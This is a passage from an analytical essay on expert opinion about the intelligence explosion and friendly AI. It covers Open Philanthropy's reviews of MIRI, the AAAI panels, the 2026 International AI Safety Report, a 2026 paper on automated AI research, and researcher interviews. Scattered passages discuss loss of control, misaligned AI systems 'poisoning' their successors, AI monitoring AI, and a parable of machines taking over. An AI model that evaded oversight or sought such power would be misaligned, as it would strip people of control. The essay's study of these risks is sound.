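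The other results were about *logical uncertainty*. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π should think a 5 as likely as a 3, even though arithmetic already determines the digit. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations, such as when two claims cannot both be true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method for learning from patterns, such as how often each digit has turned up. The confidential result, called logical induction, combined the two methods.

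Open Philanthropy asked for MIRI's predictions before it sent the papers out. Soares (2016), who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, published his predictions and his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The table compares his predictions with the results.

| Paper or result | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What the reviewers thought |
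|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | The outside reviewer found it technically impressive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | One was keen on the general area but not on the problems chosen; another was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; another thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
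| Logical induction | No forecast | No outside review |

Soares was broadly right that the reviewers would be unimpressed, though the paper that most impressed its reviewer was one that Soares had given only a 10% chance. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. One reviewer found problems in the proof of the main theorem but suspected that MIRI could fix them with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

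MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would need much longer discussions to see the point. If this is true, a bad review is only weak evidence that the work is poor. As an invented example, suppose that outside reviewers dislike 95% of poor research in an unfamiliar field and 80% of good research. Someone who gives a paper a 50% chance of being good should lower that to 46% after a bad review, or raise it to 80% after a favourable one. However, a group whose work really was poor could give the same warning.

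### The verdict and what it covered

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda. The reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the reflection paper. Together, the reviewed work was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been much faster. This was a harsh judgement given that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the reviewers saw only a small selection of its work.

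Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Companies have since built their most capable systems with deep learning, so this condition has become more likely.

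These verdicts came from two groups with different instructions. Beckstead had told Soares that the outside reviewers would assess the reasonableness of the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning, but not their significance for reducing AI risk, which he left to the advisers. The eight academics judged the quality of several papers. Nobody asked them whether an intelligence explosion was likely or whether people could build a friendly AI, so their reviews are not evidence on either question.

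The advisers' comments come closer to the subject, because MIRI hoped its work on reflection would help explain how an AI could safely change itself. One adviser expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it was useful, so the obstacle MIRI was studying would probably never arise. Another thought that an AI could trust its own reasoning on the same kind of evidence that people use. Soares answered that a rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. But he agreed with much of the criticism, including a reviewer's view that people most likely won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

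By 2016 MIRI's own director doubted that people would achieve the most ambitious version of friendly AI, in which the system is proven safe. He still thought it would be very hard to give an AI goals that suit people without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He suspected that the main disagreements were about this and about how far basic research could change the kind of AI that people build first.

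Another objection was that MIRI aimed at perfect reasoning when it should have aimed at safety. A system can miss some pattern and be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while one that satisfies MIRI's standard in the long run might still be dangerously overconfident today. The adviser preferred work like a recent fix for the way Q-learning, a common training method, systematically overestimates how well actions will turn out. Soares thought this was good research but that plenty of other people would do it without MIRI.

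MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and said most of the criticisms were reasonable. It also said the two criticised papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction, a more important result, so it remained more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year and said it could have made a case for any annual amount from $0 to $1.5 million.

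Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had worked on AI risk when few others did, and Open Philanthropy thought that supporting it would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time spent on the review, and it wasn't sure its own assessment was right. Christiano had thought about the subject longest of the four advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This might mean that he understood the work better, or that people who find a problem interesting spend longer on it.

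Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the "value alignment problem" early and in detail. The term is a newer name for much of what the Institute had called friendly AI. The announcement expressed the opinions of three people, including Karnofsky, who four years earlier had given a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would stop mattering. By 2016 he was helping to fund research on the problem, though he still doubted that MIRI's approach would solve it.

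In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount was two and a half times what it had given before and about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had since made other grants in the field and worried less that a large sum would look like a strong endorsement. But the main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the unnamed reviewer as a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

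The decision can be criticised for resting on one anonymous reviewer. Readers can't check this person's reasoning or connections, and a funder that asks enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If each of thirteen reviewers (the twelve from 2016 and this one) had a 10% chance of loving MIRI's work, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one would love it. In MIRI's defence, the outside reviewers of 2016 had never assessed logical induction, so the new review did not contradict theirs. If MIRI was right that outsiders tend to dislike its work whatever its quality, a favourable review should also count for more than an unfavourable one.

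After the review, Open Philanthropy said that its advisers' opinions and arguments, on balance, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but that the research now more clearly had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also said that it would not generally make such a large grant on the strength of one review, and that it had considered MIRI's history in the field and its unusual perspective.

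## Expert panels and joint reports

Open Philanthropy never asked its outside reviewers whether an intelligence explosion was likely. Seven years before that review, a panel of leading AI researchers had discussed the question and was sceptical. Four other groups of experts have since written joint reports on the future of AI. The latest, from September 2026, treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility that governments should urgently prepare for. Eric Horvitz, who convened the sceptical panel, co-wrote it.

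### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page about the panel lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. Among them are the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng and the philosopher Margaret Boden. The list includes nobody from the Institute's staff.

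AAAI asked the panel to consider what successes AI might have, and when, up to and beyond human-level ability. The brief mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. AAAI also asked the panel to respond to fears that people might lose control of AI. The members split into three groups, and the one led by David McAllester dealt with the pace of progress and with control. After several months of emails and phone calls, the members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

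Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The AI panel's chairs wanted to produce a report as crisp as the one from that meeting, but they didn't see the same urgency. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that AI researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing.

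The panel's best-known finding is its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The chairs described an intelligence explosion as computers one day beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves. This description doesn't specify how fast or how far the process would go. Panelists could therefore have called themselves sceptics whether they expected machines to improve each other slowly for a century or never to do so at all.

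Other parts of the report get less attention. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating systems. They thought technical work would clarify how likely each kind was. The panelists also agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Yet McAllester's group advised telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

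These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because if nobody had defined the event well enough to study its likelihood, the group had little basis for assuring the public that it was unlikely. In the group's defence, people can reasonably dismiss a vague prospect when every version they can think of looks remote, and in 2009 AI systems could do very little AI research.

More importantly, the chairs never explained why the scientists were comfortable. The interim report contains no argument against an intelligence explosion beyond the remarks about slow progress. It gives no dates or probabilities, although timing was part of the brief, and no count of how many members agreed. Six panelists, not including McAllester, were due to present highlights at a conference in July 2009, according to IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*.

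Horvitz and Selman called their report interim because the panel had not yet issued a final one. Three years later, a book on the singularity reprinted the text as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and the abstract still said that the final report had not been issued. AAAI's page has only the chairs' report, the conference slides and a link to a New York Times article. The final report seems never to have appeared, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the best-known expert verdict on the intelligence explosion.

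The 2012 reprint came with a critical reply by Itamar Arel. He argued that the panel had settled for a narrow idea of AI out of disappointment that the breakthrough researchers once hoped for had not come. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon and named "deep machine learning" as a promising line of work. He warned that dismissing the radical scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge also commented but was much less critical. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and he thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity because more and more people would work on it anyway.

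### Selman's account of the change

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He recalled that the panel had thought AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings about risk had come from outside the field, and members had found them too alarmist. But progress now seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

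His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. AI researchers had developed many techniques for reasoning, planning and search that needed a description of the system's surroundings, but nothing could supply one reliably. Even Stanley, a self-driving car of 2005, drove "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could use all the older techniques. Selman also credited deep neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed far more data and computing power. Companies such as Google and Facebook were investing on an unprecedented scale.

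These are good reasons for expecting human-level AI sooner, but none of them is about self-improvement. A researcher could accept all of them and still think each improvement in AI would be harder to find than the last. Selman's evidence is therefore mainly about whether AI systems will be able to do AI research, and much less about whether the feedback would speed up. He also gave no figures, so "a good fraction" could mean a fifth of researchers or most of them.

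Selman added that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The 2009 panel members knew what the methods of their day could do, but it was deep learning's success that changed many minds. Expert panels in general can miss advances that come from methods much of their field has abandoned.

### The AAAI panel of 2025

A later AAAI president, Francesca Rossi, chaired a new panel of 24 experienced AI researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel also surveyed 475 researchers, according to the news site AIhub. Its report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters, including one on ethics and safety and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but none of the chapter titles is about the intelligence explosion. The panel's aim, as quoted in CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), was to identify trends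 and the research still needed "to make AI more capable and reliable".

The survey's best-known result, reported in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing*, is that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current AI would lead to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's reasons were that current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't keep learning after training, lack a structured memory of events and are weak at reasoning about causes.

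The 76% doubted that scaling up present methods would produce AGI, which is different from the scepticism of 2009. Scaling might fail, and AI systems might still become good enough at programming and running experiments to help people find the methods that succeed. Somebody who expects both could answer "very unlikely" and also expect an intelligence explosion.

The 2025 panel reported dissent better than its predecessor because its percentages show that a minority disagreed. Van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies, so the answers reflect opinion in universities more than in the companies that build the largest systems. He also reported that 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. That preference about what the field should do doesn't indicate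 whether respondents thought they could make AI safe.

### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, had asked for the series of reports. The experts included an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member. The experts had full control over the content. They summarised scientific evidence and made no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* explains.

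The report's central statement on the pace of AI is that by 2030 progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". The law firm Wiggin quotes the sentence, which mentions shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown. The statement covers nearly every possible outcome, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. It gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the contributors thought dramatic acceleration had a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

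Still, the sentence marks a change from 2009, when the panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. A much larger and more international group now listed very rapid progress within four years among the plausible outcomes. The group was also more concerned about control than the earlier panel. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that AI systems had become better at working on their own, which makes it harder for people to step in, and that the risk of losing control remained.

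The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), opens with two interpretations of the use of AI inside AI companies. Some people take it as a sign that fully automated research is coming and may bring rapid acceleration. Others see it as just an extension of ordinary software tools.

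### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest joint statement so far in favour of taking the possibility seriously. Its 22 authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Two more of the authors, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto and Horvitz, had been on the 2009 panel. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

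They defined an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Unlike the 2009 description, this definition specifies how fast progress must be, but not how large the total gain must be. Progress that ran ten times faster for a year and then stalled would qualify but might fall short of the enormous gain that Good and the Institute had in mind.

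Their main conclusion was that "preliminary evidence suggests that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible." They thought AI was on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They noted that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. This is substantial progress on the long-term planning that the AAAI panel had found lacking 18 months earlier.

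The paper makes a simple estimate of how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which is why they wrote "at least millions". The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it leaves out the computing power that the AI researchers would need for experiments.

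They then went through the obstacles. The evidence is uneven:

- *Diminishing returns.* They relied on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Self-improvement accelerates if r is above 1. But in two of the three areas, the 90% range of uncertainty extends below 1.
- *Computing power.* They called the evidence mixed, relying on the study by Whitfill and Wu described earlier.
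- *Data.* The supply of internet text will be too small after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI can instead learn from its own attempts at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this may not work as well in subjects like biology.
- *Tasks that are hard to automate.* They had no measurements, only a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the problem.
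- *Slow processes.* They had no direct evidence on how far training runs, which can take three months or more, would hold things up.

Chan and colleagues used the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The first doubling of software quality would take four and a half months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. This assumes that nothing else slows progress. The result is also sensitive to r. With r = 1.2 in the simpler growth model described earlier, the same speed-up would take about three years. They warned that existing estimates of r may be too high, since they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

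This document is far better argued than the 2009 report, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. However, some of its 22 authors helped produce its evidence. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek helped write the theoretical result on hard-to-automate tasks, and Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report behind the figure that AI now produces over 80% of the company's approved code. Six of the 22, including Bengio and Hinton, also co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, so the two documents should not count as separate verdicts.

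The company affiliations could bias the paper in either direction. People at OpenAI and Anthropic may readily believe that their products are about to transform the world. But the paper also suggests that governments consider requiring such companies to report on their automated research, admit outside auditors and accept limits on how fast their systems improve, which would not obviously benefit the companies.

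Accounts of the paper tend to be firmer than the paper itself. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the authors, AI that can automate its own improvement "will" create an intelligence explosion, though Olson later adds that they consider one far from certain. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) emphasized the tenfold speed-up, and Stan emphasized the possible extinction of humanity. Even GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the institute where Alan Chan works, lists a "speed limit" on AI capabilities among the ways to meet an urgent priority. In the paper, such a limit is one of several measures policymakers "should consider".

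### What agreed wording can hide

The 2009 panel's interim report describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show how much the panelists disagreed. The phrase would fit if all 25 had put the chance at 11%. It would also fit if 20 had put it at 1% and five at 50%, which gives about the same average, but then a fifth of the panel would have thought an intelligence explosion as likely as not. The members who asked for more research might have been such a minority, or they might have been sceptics who wanted the vague idea clarified.

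The 2026 wording has the same weakness. An author who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 5% chance and one who thinks it has an 80% chance can both sign a paper that calls it possible and worthy of urgent attention. Someone who has always put the chance at 10% could have agreed with both documents. So Horvitz's name on both reports is weaker evidence that he changed his mind than it looks, although the tone has plainly changed a great deal.

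How each group was formed also affects what its conclusions show. AAAI's president picked the 2009 members before they had reached a conclusion, so their scepticism is some evidence of what senior researchers thought at the time. People who disagree with a joint paper can choose not to sign it, so twenty-two signatures show that eminent people hold the view, but not how common it is. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that Yann LeCun, whom journalists often group with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not help write the paper. He may have declined, or nobody may have asked him.

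A group could easily remedy this by having each member write down a probability for a precisely worded event before the discussion starts, then publishing the numbers anonymously. The 2025 survey came closest, but it was about scaling.

The panels said much less about friendly AI. The 2009 members reviewed work on rules for autonomous systems, some of which reminded them of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but the chairs reported no view on whether anyone could give a powerful AI the right goals. Their scepticism about losing control doesn't answer this question, because they may have thought that engineers would solve the problem or that no machine would be powerful enough to cause it.

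Selman's later slides mention "Friendly AI by design", a phrase he credited to Stuart Russell. He meant safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable limits, such as provable constraints or a second AI that monitors the first. He acknowledged that new or unpredictable environments are hard to describe, and he reported no consensus among researchers on what to do. These safeguards are closer to external constraints on an AI than to the friendly motivations that the Institute wanted.

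Chan and colleagues took the danger of bad goals much more seriously than the 2009 panel had. They warned that misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people want, could "poison" the development of their successors, and that nobody had yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee AI. They suggested, among other things, that governments might support alignment research through tax incentives, prizes and access to computing power. They did not estimate how likely that research was to succeed.

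## Interviews with researchers, 2011 to 2025

The panels published wording their members had agreed on but left out most of the members' reasons. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed individual researchers for their reasons and asked about both of the Institute's claims. In 2017 the blogger Jeff Kaufman interviewed two researchers about the risk from superintelligence. The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues were about automating AI research and barely covered friendly goals.

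### Kruel's email interviews

Kruel was an amateur who had donated to the Institute a few times, although he found some of its arguments unconvincing. He wrote to highly cited researchers, people he found through Wikipedia and web searches, and people LessWrong readers suggested. He first wrote to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never replied. The list of published interviews eventually had 36 names, including some people who were not AI researchers, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

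In his first set of questions, Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a "massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, days or five years. He also asked whether people needed to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build general AI. He later changed the wording, so the answers in this table are not all replies to the same question.

| Respondent | Chance of a rapid rise to superhuman ability | Reason or condition | Provable friendliness first? |
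|---|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Learning makes a machine better informed, not more intelligent | No |
| Tim Finin | 0.0001 in hours, 0.0001 in days, 0.01 in five years | None given | No |
| Michael Littman | Near zero in hours or days, 1% in five years | An AI would have to experiment with the world | No, because it is impossible |
| William Uther | Unlikely over any of the periods | An AI at the human level would behave like a human | Worthwhile for a few researchers |
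| Pei Wang | Not convinced that it is possible at all | The arguments rest on wrong or unsupported assumptions | Nobody can define or prove it |
| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | Reasoning is useless without understanding | Research on the risks is "not very important" |
| Laurent Orseau | Expected no sudden explosion | Evolution would have found any easy improvement to the brain | Important, but perhaps impossible |
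| J. Storrs Hall | Out of reach in 1970, probably trivial by 2050 | It depends on the price of computing | Like demanding proof that a baby will never sin |
| Paul Cohen | Days to months, once a machine understands what it reads | That first step was "still well beyond our grasp" | Not until the basic problems of intelligence are solved |
| Nils Nilsson | 5% in hours, 50% in days, 90% in five years | He took the test to be doing about 80% of human jobs | Spend a little more now and much more later |
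| Jürgen Schmidhuber | "High for the next few decades" | His own designs seemed almost ready | The attempt is doomed |
| Richard Loosemore | Near certainty, if the design is good | Faster hardware alone would do a lot | Essential, and not difficult |

The answers range from zero to near certainty, so an average would not reflect any researcher's view. Researchers who agreed about the intelligence explosion could also disagree about friendly AI. Loosemore and Schmidhuber both expected an explosion, but Loosemore thought friendliness was easy and Schmidhuber thought universal friendliness was hopeless. Littman expected neither an explosion nor a proof of safety. Nilsson, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI, thought a very fast rise was likely but put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction this century at 0.01%.

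Kevin Korb of Monash University gave AI only a 50% chance of matching people at science and engineering by 2200. But he thought an explosion would follow if researchers got there by finding a better design rather than by copying the brain in fine detail. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was at the other extreme on timing. TIME reports that he told Kruel in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

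### The reasons the respondents gave

Hayes, who worked on how computers represent knowledge, argued that a learning program is still the same program after it learns something, just as a person who learns becomes better informed but not cleverer. Language models, which learned to program by training on text, have since shown how far such learning can go. His argument also doesn't cover Good's case of a machine that designs a better machine.

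Littman, who studies how machines learn from reward, had a better argument. He thought introspection couldn't "turbocharge" intelligence, because people and machines can use a model of the world to come up with solutions but have to try them in the world to find out what works. In AI research, many of those trials run on computers, so his objection is an early form of the compute bottleneck. It supports his low figures for hours and days better than his 1% for five years, which is enough time for a great many experiments.

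Uther asked why there had been no "research lab singularity". A laboratory of 50 people can presumably do more than one person, so it could work on building a better laboratory, and so on. One of Kruel's anonymous respondents similarly said that many people had worked on AI for a long time without producing even one human-level AI. But a laboratory can't copy its best researcher or rewrite that person's brain. Hall pointed out that the owner of a human-level AI could make 20,000 copies and organise them like Google or Apple. He thought the difficulty would be economic. But he also said that most research is limited by experiments and data, which extra intelligence wouldn't supply.

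Orseau's argument about evolution resembles one Karnofsky had made to Tallinn. Orseau himself weakened it by noting that software allows things a brain does not, such as copying and perhaps extra memory. He advised preparing for a sudden explosion "just in case".

Cohen, an AI professor at the University of Arizona, came closest to making a testable prediction. He was quite sure that a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. Language models now answer difficult questions about long documents, but no such jump in productivity followed within months of their first doing so. Either Cohen was wrong about the speed or he meant a deeper kind of understanding, in which case his prediction could still be right but is much harder to test.

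*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011) contains the most technical case for an explosion. Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will serve its goal. He described a starting version that would eventually solve almost any well-defined problem nearly as fast as the best possible program, apart from a fixed amount of extra computation. The extra computation comes from searching through all possible proofs in order of length. It could be far beyond any real computer, since there are more than 10^30 strings of just 100 bits. Schmidhuber admitted that it mattered for many practical problems but expected researchers to solve this soon, though today's AI systems use different methods.

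Schmidhuber's objection to friendly AI was about who would choose the goals. He argued that once somebody published a workable recipe, many people would build such machines with many different goals, some of which would conflict with human interests. The survivors of the resulting competition would decide afterwards which values counted as good. This is a serious objection to any plan that needs every AI to be friendly. But Schmidhuber was also implicitly conceding to the Institute that a goal could survive self-modification, because a Gödel machine judges each change by the goal it already has.

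Most of the other objections concerned the word "provably". Littman observed that even people are not provably friendly to us, despite thousands of years of practice at negotiating with them. Wang, who made the same case in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, compared the demand for proof to asking the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Hall favoured ordinary testing and called it a pipe dream even to define friendliness to the human race, let alone prove it. These objections apply only to the most ambitious version of the friendly AI claim. Korb, for instance, saw "every prospect" of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards people, if anyone could build an AI at all.

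Hayes thought there was no problem to solve. He pictured a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scholar who answers questions, has no ambitions and wants to be left alone to think. This idea is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, and the weakness of both is that the machine's owners have reasons to let it act.

Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, thought people would hand over decisions to machines a little at a time because each step brought an advantage, so there would be no single moment at which a government could insist on friendliness. He illustrated this with a story he had thought up almost forty years earlier. The Soviet Union and the United States go to war, and each government asks its computer what to do. The Soviet computer recommends bombing the Kremlin first, and the American computer recommends bombing the Pentagon. Only the Soviets obey, and they win because both computers were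 right. Machines rule from then on.

### Refusals and rewording

By June 2011, most of the people Kruel had written to had not replied. He later published eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published under their names. Eight gave no view on either claim:

- Three said the subject was outside their expertise. One of them added that he might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar".
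- One worked for a company that did not allow such interviews.
- One thought email made it too hard to qualify comments.
- One did not feel comfortable answering in public.
- Two gave no real explanation.

The other three were sceptical. One doubted that a human-level AI would be much more successful than people at making itself smarter. Another called the idea of a "provably friendly" system meaningless. The third thought AI had reached an impasse that only someone comparable to Newton or Einstein could end, and preferred to leave speculation to science fiction writers.

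*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* also paraphrases four anonymous experts who were less dismissive. One found the Institute's people thoughtful but naive about human intelligence, and another thought some people's opinions were stronger than the evidence justified. A third worried most that people would lose mental skills by relying on AI, as drivers with GPS forget how to read maps. The fourth accepted that an AI could in principle take over the world but thought people were much more likely to destroy themselves in some other way first.

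Most of the researchers did not answer, but that does not make them sceptics. A roboticist who says he is no futurist has not said that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The people who did answer may not have been typical, since a researcher with a strong opinion has more reason to reply to a stranger's email.

The wording of the questions also caused problems. Hayes, Uther and Peter Bentley of University College London objected that "human-level intelligence" treats a complicated set of abilities as one quantity. Alan Bundy, a professor who had often debated the subject in public, preferred to challenge the questions' assumptions. Kruel had defined "badly done" AI as any self-modifying general AI that was not provably safe, so a researcher who thought such proofs impossible had to count every future system of this kind as badly done.

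Kruel responded by asking about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming", and later added that the AI might be better at some of these than others. This wording was much closer to what the intelligence explosion claim requires. But he also replaced the question about provable friendliness with one about the importance of researching risks before building such an AI. The new question was easier to answer, but a respondent could call the research vital without having an opinion on whether anyone could specify friendly goals.

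LessWrong's editors disagreed about how careful Kruel had been. In the edit history of the site's page *interview series on risks from ai*, one version describes the series as "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out". According to another edit, he had asked the community to refine the questions before he started.

One reader suggested that experts might be sceptical because they did not know the mathematical theory of ideal AI, including AIXI and the Gödel machine, so Kruel added a question about the theory. Uther knew all the examples and concluded that AI is hard. Orseau had written on self-modifying agents and still expected slow progress, while Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, expected fast progress. Three people can't settle the matter, but their answers show that ignorance of the theory doesn't explain all the scepticism.

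The answers were not independent of one another either. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints Kruel's standard email, which named the people who had already taken part. Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories had been enjoying the earlier interviews. He put the chance of rapid self-improvement below 1%, but called this and his other figures "wild-ass guesses". Littman had run a similar survey of his Princeton colleagues in 2001, and thought such surveys revealed more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

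### Littman again in 2017

Kaufman wanted to judge for himself how serious the risk from superintelligence was. He talked to Dario Amodei, who was then working on AI safety, and a few days later to Littman, by then a professor at Brown University. He summarised what he learned from Littman in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman, 2017).

Littman expected machines to become as intelligent as people eventually, but thought this was many breakthroughs away. He did not believe that more engineering on deep neural networks and reinforcement learning would be enough. Working with deep learning had made him less impressed by it, because published results often depended on setting many parameters just right. He concluded that nobody could yet do useful work on the risk from superintelligence. In his view, the AI risk community's deductions agreed with one another, but nobody was testing them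 against the world. When Kaufman asked about MIRI's work, Littman said it was an example of this.

Kaufman then asked about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei had co-written about practical failures in machine learning. Littman had only skimmed it, but he said that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem and that he was working on it himself. He valued the work for present-day systems but doubted that it would help with a future superintelligence, since nobody knew what one would look like. His interest in specifying goals is consistent with his earlier answer to Kruel, in which he dismissed proofs of friendliness.

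Kaufman suspected that Littman disagreed with people like Amodei mainly about whether existing techniques could lead to general AI. He tested this by asking Littman to suppose that they could, but the result was inconclusive. Littman found the idea so far from his beliefs that he had trouble reasoning about it, though he thought he probably still wouldn't rank loss of control among the most urgent problems.

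Littman's case for waiting has weakened, because it depended on the view that existing methods were not leading anywhere near general AI, and those methods have since produced AI that does substantial research tasks. Researchers can now run safety experiments on such systems, which also answers part of his complaint about untested reasoning. He also warned in a follow-up email that intelligence is not a physical quantity like energy, so more computation does not necessarily produce more of whatever makes intelligence powerful. That criticism is still relevant to any forecast that converts computing power directly into a number of AI researchers.

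### The interviews of 2025

Field, the lead author, and his colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Eight came from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them made in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study. Field asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

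Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The main reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would make other risks worse by speeding everything up at once. In 17 transcripts, participants worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

Yet Field and colleagues also found technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 transcripts. With only 25 participants, at least 11 must have both expressed such doubts and ranked automated research among the worst risks. It is reasonable to hold both views, because AI that makes research three times faster could be dangerous for a government that needs years to pass a law, even if research never got any faster than that.

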